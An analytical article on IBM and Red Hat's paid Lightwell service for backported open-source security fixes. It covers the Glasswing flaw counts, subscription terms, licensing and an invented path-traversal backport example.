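# Project Lightwell's paid open-source security fixes and what they mean for maintainers

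## What Project Lightwell is and why it was created

Project Lightwell is a paid service from IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat that supplies repaired versions of other people's open-source software packages. AI models and engineers at the two companies look for security flaws in the packages, then write and test repairs. Customers pay an annual subscription for access to the results. The companies say they also send the repairs to the original projects, which would let anyone use them for free. IBM and Red Hat announced the service on 28 May 2026 and dropped "Project" from its name when they began selling it in July.

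### Why old code stays in use

Open-source software is code whose authors let anyone use, change and redistribute it. A project usually has one or a few maintainers, who review proposed changes and release new versions, often without pay. Programmers call the project "upstream" of everyone who repackages or uses its code.

Almost all business applications use existing software packages. A bank's programmers, for example, write the code specific to the bank and use packages for the rest, such as reading a file format or encrypting a connection. These packages are the application's dependencies, and most have dependencies of their own. A build tool, the program that assembles the application, downloads them all from a registry, a server such as Maven Central for Java or PyPI for Python.

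A known security flaw usually has a CVE, a public identifier for that specific flaw. The maintainers typically fix it in their newest version and tell users to upgrade. Upgrading takes an afternoon for a small program but can be a project with its own budget for a payment system, because the organization has often pinned the dependency. Pinning means telling the build tool to fetch one exact version, perhaps many years old, because the application works with that version.

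The new release contains the fix along with everything else the maintainers have changed in the meantime. If a function has a new name or returns a slightly different result, the application's own code has to change to match. SiliconANGLE's *IBM, Red Hat launch $5B Project Lightwell to boost open-source security* (2026) describes this problem and adds that older versions often have no patch immediately available. Even an upgrade that breaks nothing costs money, because someone has to check it. In its July launch announcement, Red Hat blames much of the delay on lengthy regression testing, which means rerunning an application's tests to see whether an update has damaged something that used to work.

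A backport fixes the flaw without requiring the upgrade. An engineer takes only the fix from the new version and adapts it to the old one, so the application can keep the version of the dependency it was built around.

### Red Hat's Linux subscription

Ashley (2026) points out in *IBM and Red Hat Bet $5B on Curating the Open Source Supply* that Red Hat has been selling backports for three decades. (Mitch Ashley is an analyst at Futurum, a research firm that does business with many of the technology companies it covers.) Red Hat's best-known product, Red Hat Enterprise Linux, is a version of the Linux operating system made from upstream packages that the company selects, builds and maintains for years. The source code is public, but customers pay for the maintained product and the support around it.

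Red Hat's *Backporting Security Fixes* gives an example from Red Hat Enterprise Linux 6, which came with version 5.3 of PHP, a language for writing websites. The PHP project stopped issuing fixes for 5.3 on 14 August 2014. Two months later, a flaw was disclosed, CVE-2014-3670, that let a remote attacker crash a PHP application and possibly run code on the machine. The project fixed it in PHP 5.4, but many Red Hat customers could not move to 5.4 without checking and perhaps rewriting their websites. Red Hat therefore isolated the fix, made sure it had no unwanted side effects, and applied it to 5.3, so those customers could fix the flaw without upgrading to 5.4.

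The repaired package is still labeled PHP 5.3, and some security scanners check only the version number, so they still report a flaw that is no longer there. Red Hat publishes machine-readable advisories so that scanners can identify repaired packages.

Red Hat's *Security Update Policy* also warns that the company may be unable to supply updates for versions past their supported life, although it now sells an add-on that covers any version of its Linux, with no fixed end date. So the idea of paying to stay safely on old code is much older than Lightwell and isn't specific to AI.

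### Extending it to everyone else's libraries

IBM's product page, *Lightwell* (2026), presents the service as the same maintenance model extended "far beyond its traditional product footprint". According to The Stack's *Red Hat's $5 billion answer to Mythos*, which draws on interviews with two Red Hat executives, customers point their build tools at a Red Hat registry, and Red Hat handles scanning, backports and upstream contributions.

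Red Hat chose PHP 5.3 for Red Hat Enterprise Linux 6, so it had only one version of PHP to maintain there. At a large bank, by contrast, hundreds of teams have separately chosen which versions of a Java library to run over many years. Julio Guijarro, Red Hat's chief technology officer for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, told The Stack that customers are finding the same library in their systems hundreds of times, in different versions and variants. A single flaw in that library may need many separate backports, each with its own testing. Automation matters most for this part of the work, which also helps explain the companies' stated ambition to expand the catalog. Red Hat expects it to grow from thousands of repaired packages to millions.

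Lightwell is also meant to cover a wider range of code. Until now, IBM and Red Hat patched components inside their own platforms, but Lightwell would extend to independent libraries, programming-language tools, AI frameworks and software for streaming data. Red Hat's May announcement says that IBM uses more than 62,000 open-source packages and has deep expertise in over 10,000 of them, or about one in six. Customers' applications will contain packages that IBM doesn't use.

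The comparison with Linux also tends to obscure where some of Lightwell's fixes originate. In the PHP case, the upstream project had already written the fix, and Red Hat backported it. Lightwell does that too, but it also repairs flaws that nobody had reported before. Because these have no upstream fix, Red Hat develops one first, and the maintainers then receive it as an outside proposal.

Ashley sees the announcement as "less about AI and more about expanding a proven commercial model" into a larger market. That seems right as a description of the product, but it does not explain the timing.

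### Flaws found faster than people repair them

In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began Project Glasswing. The project gives selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws, so that they can fix important software before attackers have something similar. Ashesh Badani, Red Hat's chief product officer, told The Stack that Lightwell grew out of Glasswing. He said customers with access to Mythos began to wonder how exposed they were. Red Hat offered to help with the software it distributes, but the customers wanted coverage for every open-source package they ran in production. IBM joined Glasswing on 19 May, nine days before it announced Lightwell, according to StorageReview's *IBM and Red Hat Launch $5B Project Lightwell, Join Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*.

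The May announcement bases its case on one number, saying that Mythos Preview "identified" nearly 3,900 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in open-source software. StorageReview repeats the wording. But Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the 22 May update that the number comes from, gives it as a projection.

Anthropic had run the model over more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic's own staff, had by then checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They found that 1,587 were real, and that 1,094 were both real and of high or critical severity. Anthropic applied that last rate to the whole list:

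6,202 × (1,094 ÷ 1,752) ≈ 3,870

People had confirmed 1,094 serious flaws, and the other 2,800 or so were an estimate of what further checking would find. Anthropic says the model is "on track to have surfaced" nearly 3,900. Ashley writes that it is "on track to confirm" them, which is still a forecast but credits the model with confirmation work that humans did. The press release presents the forecast as a finished count.

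The forecast assumes that the unchecked flaws resemble the 1,752 checked ones, which Anthropic does not describe as a random sample. Later results are mildly reassuring. By 2 November, the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 findings of all severities and judged 94.2% of them real, according to Anthropic's (2026) public dashboard for the program. That supports the claim that the model rarely invents flaws, but it is weaker evidence about severity, which accounts for most of the drop from 6,202 to 3,900.

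For Lightwell's purposes, the number of repairs matters more than the number of flaws. Anthropic estimated in May that it had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. It said the figure was low because most reports were recent and still inside the usual 90-day window before publication, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and the people fixing them were overloaded. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

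The first of those reasons should have faded by the autumn, so the later counts are a fair test of it. On 22 May the dashboard listed 1,596 reported flaws of all severities across 281 projects, with 97 flaws patched, according to a message in the mailing-list archive of Openwall (2026). On 2 November it listed 5,087 reported flaws across 680 projects, with 629 flaws patched. The patched share doubled from about 6% to about 12%, but maintainers still fell further behind, as the number of reported flaws without a known patch roughly tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460.

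These counts are rough. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without an outside check, and according to the dashboard, they may include false positives. "Patched" covers only patches Anthropic knows about. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says the company lowered several totals in November after discovering that many of its reports were duplicates, so duplicates may also have inflated the May total.

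Outsiders have been uneasy about the data from the start. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier noted in June that almost none of the flaws had a patch, said something about the data seemed "fishy", and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding the details. Anthropic publishes a finding's details once its disclosure window closes. The security company VulnCheck reviewed the published findings and found 18 flaws that had patches before Anthropic reported them, as well as some totals that were inconsistent with each other. Errors of that size could not close a gap of more than 4,000, but the gap would narrow if a large share of the unchecked reports were false positives.

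The Glasswing numbers are good evidence that finding flaws has become much faster than fixing them, but they don't measure how many flaws are in the code that Lightwell's customers run. Most of the findings that Anthropic has published by name are memory errors, such as writing past the end of a buffer or using memory that has already been released, in programs such as Wireshark, FreeRDP, wolfSSL and LibreOffice. Java's design prevents most errors of that type, and Lightwell's work so far has centered on Java libraries.

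Old versions of open-source software have always had many known flaws. Red Hat cites the security company Black Duck's average of 581 per codebase. Many organizations could live with these flaws as long as turning one into a working attack took a skilled person's time. Gunnar Hellekson, who runs Lightwell at Red Hat, says that AI agents now exploit old dependencies "at machine speed", regardless of whether a codebase is ten years old. If he is right, staying on a pinned version without fixes has become riskier even though the version itself hasn't changed.

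### From the announcement to December 2026

- 28 May: IBM and Red Hat announce Project Lightwell with a $5 billion commitment and more than 20,000 engineers. Red Hat names eleven financial institutions as early adopters: the card companies Visa and Mastercard, four Wall Street firms (Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, JPMorganChase and Citi), and Wells Fargo, Bank of America, State Street, BNY and Royal Bank of Canada.
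- 8 July: Sales begin, the date that IBM (2026) puts on the launch announcement. Any organization can subscribe to Lightwell Network, the self-service tier, which opens with more than 6,500 repaired packages. The higher tier, Clearinghouse Premier, admits only financial firms that qualify.
- 4 August: IBM (2026) offers Lightwell at no charge to more than 185 research universities and 100 large nongovernmental organizations and think tanks in the United States. The catalog has passed 8,000 package versions and includes fixes for 64 flaws that nobody had disclosed before.
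- 6 October: Clearinghouse Premier opens to any enterprise, as Rudra (2026), in *Red Hat's Lightwell Doesn't Wait for Upstream Maintainers to Act*, reports. Red Hat puts the number of previously unknown flaws it has repaired in Java libraries at 400.
- 19 November: Lagonsin (2026), in *IBM & Red Hat put Lightwell on Microsoft Marketplace*, reports that customers can now buy Lightwell Network through Microsoft's online store for business software, by private offer.
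- 1 December: IBM and Red Hat announce the same arrangement with Amazon Web Services. Eligible customers can count the purchase toward money they have already promised to spend with Amazon.

Ashley considers the eleven institutions perhaps the strongest point in the May announcement, since firms with large security teams would be unlikely to hand over such work without a good reason. That reasoning is fair, but it shows only that banks have the problem. The announcement came out when their deployments were just beginning, and it contains no results from them. The institutions were also helping to design the service, so they have a say in what it covers and are not ordinary customers.

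The growth figures in the timeline all come from the companies. The August announcement counts package versions, so a library that Lightwell has repaired in fifty versions could account for fifty of the 8,000, and the number of distinct libraries may be far smaller. Language coverage is also less certain than the launch suggested. In July Red Hat described a catalog spanning Java and Python, but in October Rudra lists Python as still on the roadmap, along with JavaScript and .NET. The 400 newly found flaws are all in Java libraries. Poireault (2026), in *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities*, gives the figure as "over 400" since a launch in June, a month that matches neither the announcement nor the start of sales. IBM reported 64 in August, so Lightwell would have repaired more than 330 previously unknown flaws in about two months. Upstream maintainers have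 to be told about each of these changes and review it.

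## What subscribers get and what the terms exclude

IBM and Red Hat sell Lightwell as an annual subscription with two tiers. Lightwell Network gives subscribers access to the packages Red Hat has already repaired. Lightwell Clearinghouse, which launched as Clearinghouse Premier, includes everything in the Network and lets subscribers request repairs to the packages and versions they run.

| | Lightwell Network | Lightwell Clearinghouse |
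|---|---|---|
| Who can join | Any organization | Organizations that Red Hat considers eligible |
| What members receive | Signed packages, with source code and SBOMs | The same, plus repairs they have requested and help with disclosing flaws |
| Who chooses which flaws to fix | Red Hat | The customer proposes, Red Hat approves |
| Support | Help with getting access, but none with applying patches | Red Hat's technical account managers for security |

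Clearinghouse customers can make requests only "for approved scope", according to Red Hat's product page, so the company has to agree to what they may ask for. The page also lists "applicable anonymized request visibility" as a benefit. Red Hat doesn't explain the phrase, but it probably means that members can see some of each other's requests without the names. Rudra reports that members also learn about some flaws before the public does.

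### What a Network member downloads

Red Hat's *Get started* (2026), the setup guide for Lightwell Network, describes two repositories for each programming language. The Validated repository holds packages with the same code as the upstream release. Red Hat rebuilds them and supplies an SBOM and a signed record of each package's origin. These packages protect against tampering between the project's source code and the registry, but they contain no extra security fixes.

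The repaired packages are in the Remediated repository. Red Hat adds a suffix to each package's upstream version number, so 5.3.17.rhlw-00001 is upstream version 5.3.17 with Red Hat's first set of security patches. If Red Hat later fixes another flaw in that version, it releases 5.3.17.rhlw-00002, which contains both sets of patches. Red Hat says each patch contains only the fix.

To download any of this, a build tool has to present a certificate tied to the member's organization, or the server refuses the request.

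The July guide lists addresses for both Java and Python repositories, although Python was still on Red Hat's roadmap in October. An organization that mostly runs Python should check how many repaired packages the Python repository holds before it subscribes.

Other companies already sell something similar. In July, FOSS Force, a news site covering open-source software, compared Lightwell Network to TuxCare's Endless Lifecycle Support, which has supplied fixes for out-of-date operating systems and other software for years. The site considered TuxCare's service broader and less tied to one vendor.

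### Red Hat decides what to fix

Red Hat's short scope-of-coverage policy is the closest thing to a public promise to Network members. It applies only to Lightwell Network, so Clearinghouse customers would need to look in their own contracts for anything stronger.

Under the policy, Red Hat commits to the following:

- giving members access to the repositories and keeping them available
- fixing high-priority flaws in the packages it covers, which it calls Lightwell Libraries
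- backporting those fixes to older versions
- signing the repaired packages and recording where they came from
- submitting the fixes to the upstream projects
- maintaining a fix itself until the upstream project accepts one.

The second commitment applies only if Red Hat covers the package and the flaw is high priority "as determined by Red Hat". The policy also leaves every repaired package to Red Hat's discretion, based on how severe the flaw is, how easily an attacker could exploit it and how much it affects the wider software ecosystem. There is no deadline for a fix.

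Suppose a bank runs an obscure Java library for reading an old payment format, and a scanner finds a moderate-severity flaw in it. The flaw could be urgent for the bank, because the library handles outside data and an auditor wants the finding closed. But few other organizations use the library, so the flaw would rank low on ecosystem impact. Network membership doesn't entitle the bank to a fix. The bank can upgrade, write its own backport, wait for the maintainers or apply to join the Clearinghouse.

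This is a much smaller promise than IBM made when it announced the service. Rob Thomas, IBM's senior vice president of software, told Reuters that clients would get a stamp of approval that their open source is "safe to use in production" (Rooprai, *IBM commits $5 billion to secure open-source software*). Red Hat's policy contains no such assurance. A Network member can install every repaired package and still be running software with known flaws that Red Hat chose not to fix.

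Some discretion is hard to avoid, because no company could promise to fix every flaw in every version of every open-source package. The policy at least states its criteria, but they are loose enough that a member could rarely show that Red Hat had broken them.

### What the policy leaves to others

The policy excludes four kinds of work, including technical help with applying patches, which customers will probably notice first. Red Hat's ordinary subscriptions include support, and Red Hat advertises round-the-clock help for unlimited incidents in its subscription guide. Lightwell Network has no traditional technical support. The member's own staff must connect the build tools to the registry, find which applications use the flawed version, switch them to the repaired one, and rebuild, test and deploy them.

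However, Red Hat's *Get help with the Lightwell Network* tells members to open a support case to report a problem or request assistance. The two documents are consistent if support staff handle problems with the service, such as failed logins or missing packages, and leave the patching to the customer. Red Hat should make this clearer.

Customers can separately buy the help that the subscription excludes. Accenture, Deloitte, Infosys and other partners offer to match customers' SBOMs to the catalog and connect their systems to the registry. IBM also sells security services for Lightwell. Organizations without engineers to spare may have to pay for such services on top of the subscription.

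Red Hat also won't debug the customer's application. Its *Patch delivery lifecycle* says the company tests repaired packages to make sure they behave as before. But Red Hat can't know everything a customer's application relies on. An application might depend on the behavior that made the library unsafe, such as accepting a malformed file that the repaired version rejects. A small patch leaves much less to check than an upgrade, but the customer still has to run its own regression tests.

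The policy is also unclear about what happens when one of Red Hat's patches causes a new problem. It excludes non-security bugs "in upstream libraries", but a bug that Red Hat introduced wouldn't be in the upstream library. Red Hat would presumably fix its own mistakes, and the numbered suffixes make it easy to release a corrected build, but the policy doesn't commit it to doing so.

Lightwell doesn't fix ordinary bugs that were already in the library. If version 5.3.17 rounds some numbers incorrectly, the repaired version will too. The maintainers may have corrected the rounding in a later release, but the customer is paying for Lightwell because it can't easily move to that release. The customer can patch the library itself or ask the maintainers to fix a version they stopped working on years ago. Ordinary bugs aren't always easy to tell from security bugs. A crash may be a nuisance in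 one application but let an attacker shut down a public website in another. Red Hat decides which bugs count as security bugs.

The last exclusion covers new features and improvements in speed or function. This suits a service that aims to change as little as possible, since every added feature would take the repaired copy further from the original and give customers more to test. It also leaves all development of the library to the upstream project, so customers who want new features or improvements eventually have to upgrade.

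### Who can join the Clearinghouse

Published descriptions conflict on who can join the Clearinghouse. In July, IBM and Red Hat limited it to financial services and admitted only "qualified participating organizations", citing specialized legal, geographic and disclosure rules. They planned to add government, healthcare and telecommunications later.

On 6 October, Poireault reported that the Clearinghouse had become generally available after a pilot phase. Rudra wrote that any enterprise could sign up directly. But Red Hat's product page, which was advertising an event on 12 November, calls the Clearinghouse "selective" and "generally available to eligible organizations". IBM's product page still describes it as a service for preselected customers in critical infrastructure, with a broader release to come.

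IBM's page is probably out of date. The other accounts are mostly consistent if "generally available" has its usual software meaning, that a product has finished its trial phase and is on sale. The seller can still turn buyers away. So the industry restriction has gone and any enterprise can apply, but Red Hat decides whom to accept. It tells interested organizations to work with it to determine whether the Clearinghouse is appropriate for them. The product page gives no eligibility criteria.

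Joining the Network is simpler, though not fully self-service either. Members download packages themselves, but *Lightwell Network*, a page on Red Hat's customer portal, tells newcomers to contact the sales team for access.

### What it costs

IBM and Red Hat haven't published a price for either tier. Red Hat's product page has a form for contacting sales. In their 1 December announcement, the companies say Amazon's marketplace sells Lightwell Network through private offers, in which the seller quotes a price to each customer.

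The early reports that customers would pay according to use go back to Rooprai's Reuters story of 28 May, nearly six weeks before sales began. After speaking to Thomas, Rooprai wrote that subscriptions were "likely priced by the number of packages used". This was Rooprai's paraphrase of a plan, and the launch announcement and product pages neither confirm nor withdraw it.

It is also unclear what would count as a package. A large bank may use one Java library in fifty versions across hundreds of applications, which IBM could charge for as one package or as fifty. If it charged per version, the customers with the most old versions, who need Lightwell most, would pay the most. Dependencies of dependencies raise the same problem, since an application may contain hundreds of packages that its programmers never chose.

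Red Hat's general contract terms don't settle how it charges for Lightwell. Its *Product Appendix 1 Software and Support Subscriptions* (2026) lists the units in which the company charges, including processor cores, users and gigabytes of memory, and packages aren't among them. But the list dates from February, three months before Lightwell was announced, and each customer's order form names the units that apply to its purchase. The certificates weakly suggest a flat fee because they control access to whole repositories rather than single packages, although Red Hat could also count downloads.

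### Whether customers may share repaired packages

Members receive source code and finished packages. Whether they may redistribute either depends on the package's open-source license and their contract with Red Hat.

Red Hat's public list of agreements does not include a Lightwell contract, and the product appendices on it all predate the service. The closest match is the appendix for software subscriptions, since Red Hat sells Lightwell Network as a subscription and customers download the software to their own systems. A different appendix covers online services, and Lightwell customers may also have signed terms that aren't public. Red Hat's standard terms are therefore only a guide to what a Lightwell contract probably contains.

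Red Hat's *Product Appendix 1 Software and Support Subscriptions* (July 2025 edition) allows customers to use subscription services only internally. They may not provide any part of the services to third parties or use them "in connection with any redistribution of Software". The services include software maintenance, which would normally cover security patches.

According to the same document, nothing in the agreement limits a customer's rights under an open-source license, including the right to copy, modify and distribute the code. Unauthorized use of the services breaches the contract but leaves those rights intact. A customer could therefore publish a repaired package as the license allows and still breach its contract with Red Hat.

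The restriction on redistribution matters most to companies that sell software. Under the standard terms, a company may run its own online service on systems it controls, so a bank could use a repaired library in its banking website. A firm that sells banking software for other companies to install would have to ship the library with its product. That looks like redistribution, so the firm would probably need separate permission from Red Hat.

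The contract could also discourage customers from sharing fixes. An engineer at a subscribing company might want to send Red Hat's backport to the upstream maintainers, or post it where other users of the old version can find it. The license may well allow this, but a cautious company lawyer would tell the engineer to leave the sharing to Red Hat.

### How the license changes the answer

Red Hat's own obligations depend on the license of the original code. The GNU General Public License (GPL) requires anyone who distributes a program covered by it to make the source code available to recipients under the same license, without further restricting their rights under it. If Red Hat repairs a GPL library and gives a customer the finished package, the customer is entitled to the source code of the repair and may publish it.

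The permissive MIT and Apache licenses let a company change the code and distribute the result without releasing the source of its changes, as long as it keeps the required notices. The Apache license also explicitly lets a company put its own changes under different terms. Many of the best-known Java libraries, including Log4j and the Spring Framework, use the Apache license, so Red Hat could legally sell repaired versions of them without releasing the source of the repairs.

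Red Hat gives members the source and says that it submits fixes upstream. For permissively licensed packages, though, this is company policy, and Red Hat could change it without breaking the license. Before sharing a repair, members should check which license Red Hat has put on it, since the original project's license doesn't determine whether they may share it.

Red Hat has restricted access to source code before. Until June 2023 it published the source of Red Hat Enterprise Linux publicly, and projects such as AlmaLinux and Rocky Linux used it to make free systems that matched Red Hat's releases. Red Hat then limited that source to customers and partners. The public could still see the code of CentOS Stream, the development version that runs slightly ahead of each release. AlmaLinux stopped making an exact copy, while Rocky Linux found other ways to get the source.

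Critics argued that Red Hat was punishing customers for using a right the GPL gives them, since those who republished the source could lose their subscriptions. Red Hat replied that it complied with the license and that companies that only rebuilt its code added nothing of value.

The dispute shows how much Red Hat can restrict even when the GPL applies, and permissive licenses would let it go further. It doesn't show that Red Hat plans to do the same with Lightwell. A fix that the upstream project accepts becomes public, whatever Red Hat later does with its registry. The repaired builds of old versions are easier to restrict, and Red Hat already offers them only to members.

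Red Hat's guide to its subscriptions says that customers whose subscriptions have all expired may keep using the software but get no more fixes. For Lightwell, the certificate could cause an extra problem. An application set to use 5.3.17.rhlw-00002 needs that exact package each time someone rebuilds it. If a former member can no longer download the package and hasn't kept a copy, the build will fail. Many large organizations keep local copies of their dependencies, but a smaller one might discover the problem only after leaving.

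### Who gets it for free

In August, IBM (2026) announced a free program for American universities, nongovernmental organizations and think tanks. Participants get the growing library of repaired packages, along with source code and SBOMs, and don't have to give IBM or Red Hat access to their own code, data or research. This description matches Lightwell Network, and IBM doesn't mention the customer-specific requests that distinguish the Clearinghouse.

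These institutions may get more help with applying patches than paying Network members. IBM promises them "information and support" to assess the open-source software they use and integrate the repaired packages, but Red Hat's policy for the Network excludes technical help with applying patches. The extra help is sensible because many universities and charities have few security engineers, which is IBM's stated reason for the program.

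Maintainers and small companies aren't among the groups IBM names, and Red Hat's product page lists no free version of Lightwell for them. A maintainer who works at one of the chosen universities might get access through the university, but not for maintaining a project, even one whose code Lightwell repairs and sells.

Maintainers don't need a subscription to receive the fixes that Red Hat submits to their projects, but having one would still be useful. If a user reports a crash in a version of a library whose number ends in ".rhlw-00002", a maintainer without a subscription can see that Red Hat has changed the code but can't download the package to check whether the patch caused the crash. Giving the maintainers of each repaired library free read access would solve this and would probably cost Red Hat very little.

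A small company can use the upstream fix if it can upgrade. If it has pinned an old version for the same reasons as a bank, it needs to buy a subscription at whatever price Red Hat quotes or backport the fix itself. Red Hat does give away a catalog of Hardened Images, small, ready-made software bundles on which developers can build applications. They are useful for new applications but don't repair an old library inside an existing one.

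## How a flaw is found, fixed and delivered

Poireault divides the Clearinghouse's work into seven steps:

1. A customer reports a flaw in a particular package or version.
2. Red Hat triages the report, deciding whether the flaw is real, how serious it is and what to do about it.
3. Red Hat writes a patch or backport for the exact version the customer runs.
4. Red Hat coordinates with the upstream project to make sure the fix is technically acceptable.
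5. Red Hat builds the corrected package on its own servers.
6. Red Hat signs the package.
7. The customer deploys it.

In this invented example, an insurer's claims application lets people upload zip files and uses version 1.4.2 of a Java library to unpack them into the folder `/app/in`. A zip file stores a name for each file inside it, and the library uses those names without checking them. An attacker uploads a zip file containing a file named `../config.xml`. The two dots mean "go up one folder", so the library writes the file to `/app/config.xml` and overwrites the application's settings. The library's maintainers fixed this in version 3, which also renamed most of the functions that the insurer's code relies on.

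### Report and triage

To report a flaw, the insurer must be a Clearinghouse customer. It sends Red Hat the library's name, the version and whatever evidence it has, such as a CVE number or a scanner alert. Red Hat's chief executive, Matt Hicks, said in an interview with CRN (*Red Hat CEO Matt Hicks*) that the Clearinghouse costs about $5 million per account and the Network slightly under $1 million per account. Red Hat therefore seems to have dropped its early plan to charge by the number of software packages, though Hicks expects to change how the offerings are packaged again.

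It is less clear who finds unpublished flaws. In an episode of the podcast Open Source Security (2026) recorded on 1 July, Máirín Duffy, a distinguished engineer at Red Hat, said that Lightwell's design partners were bringing the company flaws they had found themselves, and that there was no shortage of them. Red Hat was scanning its own products with AI, but most of Lightwell's libraries are not part of those products.

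A week later, IBM's launch announcement described an AI pipeline that identifies flaws as well as repairing them. In October, IBM (2026) said Lightwell had "identified and remediated" more than 400 previously unknown flaws. Either Red Hat began scanning these libraries over the summer, or the 400 include flaws that customers found, or both. The October announcement doesn't give a breakdown.

Triage starts with checking whether version 1.4.2 has the flaw. A public advisory might list every version before 3 as affected only because the maintainers never checked the old ones. Someone has to look for the faulty code in 1.4.2 and try the attack on it. According to Duffy, Red Hat is building AI agents to automate both triage and repair, and it passes tricky cases to human experts. At the end of triage, Red Hat decides whether 1.4.2 is vulnerable, how severe the problem is and whether to fix it.

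Triage can miss real flaws or raise false alarms. An agent might search version 1.4.2 for the function that the maintainers repaired in version 3, fail to find it, and wrongly conclude that the old version is safe. It might also report a flaw where the maintainers see none, for example because they expect each application to check file names before it calls the library. Duffy recommends that projects write down such expectations, including which inputs they consider untrusted, so that AI scanners raise fewer false alarms. She points to the security document of glibc, a basic Linux library, as a good model.

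### Why the version 3 patch doesn't fit

A patch is a list of lines to add and remove, along with a few neighboring lines that show the patching tool where to make the change. In version 3, a single function works out where every unpacked file should go. The maintainers' patch adds a check to that function:

```java
Path target = folder.resolve(entry.name()).normalize();
if (!target.startsWith(folder)) throw new UnsafeEntryException();
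```

The first line works out the file's final location, after following any double dots. The second stops if that location is outside the folder.

Version 1.4.2 doesn't have this function. Its code for zip files and its code for tar files, another archive format, work out the location separately. The patching tool can't find the neighboring lines, so it fails.

Pasting the two lines in by hand doesn't work either. They use Java's `Path` type, which treats a location as a series of folder names, but 1.4.2 stores locations as plain text. They also raise a new kind of error, which 1.4.2 doesn't define and the insurer's application has never had to handle. If the backport introduced that error, a malicious upload could crash the application.

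The backport therefore has to carry over the idea of the fix but rewrite the code. It has to work in two places, compare locations stored as text, and report problems with an error the application already handles. It also has to keep the names and inputs of the library's functions unchanged, or the insurer would have to change its own code, which it is paying to avoid.

Red Hat's descriptions of who writes this code differ. In an early post, Chris Wright, Red Hat's chief technology officer, described AI handling the "high-volume threat ingestion" and expert engineers making the fixes. According to Red Hat's Lightwell Network documentation, AI helps generate the patches, and every AI-generated patch goes through automated tests and "human validation" before distribution. Duffy similarly describes agents doing the routine parts of backporting and experts taking over the difficult ones. These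 later accounts describe the working system, so AI probably drafts many of the patches, though Red Hat hasn't said what share.

Passing the difficult cases to experts works only if someone, or some program, recognizes that they are difficult. The insurer's backport looks easy.

### How a patch can pass its tests and still be wrong

Suppose an AI agent proposes three versions of the backport. Patch A rejects any file name that contains two dots. Patch B works out the file's final path and checks that it begins with `/app/in`. Patch C does the same but checks for `/app/in/`, with a slash at the end.

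| File name in the archive | What should happen | Patch A | Patch B | Patch C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `form.pdf` | Unpack | Unpacks | Unpacks | Unpacks |
| `../config.xml` | Refuse | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| `scans/../form.pdf` | Unpack | **Refuses** | Unpacks | Unpacks |
| `../in-archive/claims.csv` | Refuse | Refuses | **Unpacks** | Refuses |

The first two rows are the obvious tests: an ordinary file still unpacks, and the published attack fails. All three patches pass them.

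The file name in the third row used to work, but Patch A breaks it. The name is odd but harmless, because it goes into a folder and straight back out, so the file ends up inside `/app/in`. If an old scanning program at one of the insurer's branches produces names like that, those claims will stop arriving.

Patch B fixes only part of the flaw. The file in the last row goes to `/app/in-archive`, a different folder whose name starts with the same letters as the intended folder's, so an attacker can still overwrite old claims. The maintainers' version 3 code doesn't have this problem, because `Path` compares whole folder names. The mistake appears only when someone translates the check into the older style.

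Patch C is correct for all four names, but if the agent added it only to the code that handles zip files, the same attack would still work in a tar file. None of the four tests would reveal this, since they all use zip files.

A thorough test of the backport would therefore include:

- the library's own tests for version 1.4.2, to check that old behavior survives
- the published attack, run against the unpatched library first to confirm that it works there
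- variations on the attack, including other file names and every archive format
- the insurer's application, compiled against the original 1.4.2 and run with the repaired library.

Red Hat is responsible for the first three, but only the insurer can do the last one properly. Red Hat's documentation doesn't list the tests the company runs.

Hicks told CRN that quality was Lightwell's first focus, and that being confident in a patch meant doing "the uncomfortable work of building exploits". This is good practice, because it is a stricter test than confirming that the library still runs and would catch a patch that does nothing. But an exploit tests only one attack, so patch B, which stops the published attack, could pass. Hicks didn't say whether Red Hat builds an exploit for every patch.

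Human validation might catch the rest, depending on how long a reviewer spends on each patch. Hicks gave CRN a hypothetical in which Lightwell adds 10,000 packages a week. At an hour per package, reviewing them would take 250 people working full time. IBM and Red Hat say they have committed more than 20,000 engineers, so they could staff that. But Red Hat doesn't define "validation", so the checks could be much less thorough.

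### Upstream coordination

The maintainers of the original library are most likely to spot a bad backport because they know, for example, that tar files have their own code. In this step, Red Hat shows them the fix, and they approve it, object or don't reply.

Josh Bressers, who hosts the Open Source Security podcast, used to work on Red Hat's security response team. He told Duffy that when he took patches to upstream projects in about 2004, maintainers told him that a patch he thought correct was the wrong way to fix the problem. People wrote those patches, so an AI system that matched a good Red Hat engineer would still face the same objection. Duffy agreed that the work depends on human relationships with each project, which agents won't replace.

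It isn't clear that the maintainers see the fix in time to prevent a mistake. Poireault puts upstream coordination before the build, but Red Hat's patch lifecycle page puts it after deployment. That page isn't strictly in order, since it also lists testing after distribution but says testing comes first. However, Gunnar Hellekson, Lightwell's general manager, also writes in a post for Red Hat that Clearinghouse customers deploy a fix within hours, before the patch goes upstream. Hicks likewise told CRN that Red Hat has had to "get patches out first".

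At least some customers probably install fixes that no upstream maintainer has reviewed. For those fixes, Red Hat's tests and reviewers are the only check before deployment. If the maintainers later fix the flaw differently, customers who installed Red Hat's version will be running a fork of the project.

The insurer's case is simpler because the flaw is public and version 3 already has a fix. Red Hat might only need to ask the maintainers whether its backport misses anything, but they may have no interest in a version they abandoned years ago.

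### Building and signing the package

Red Hat builds the corrected source code into a package that Java can run, using its own servers. It doesn't modify the maintainers' finished package. The build produces the new package, a software bill of materials (SBOM) and a provenance record of where and from what the package was built. Nearly all of this work is automated, and Red Hat's documentation doesn't mention using AI for it.

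Old code can be hard to build. Version 1.4.2 may need an old compiler, or other packages that are no longer available. If Red Hat uses a newer compiler with the wrong settings, the compiled code may not start on the insurer's older version of Java, even though the source code is correct.

Red Hat's signing system then calculates a fingerprint from the package's contents and signs the fingerprint with a secret key. The insurer's software recalculates the fingerprint and checks it against the signature with a matching public key. Changing even one byte of the package would change the fingerprint, so the check would fail.

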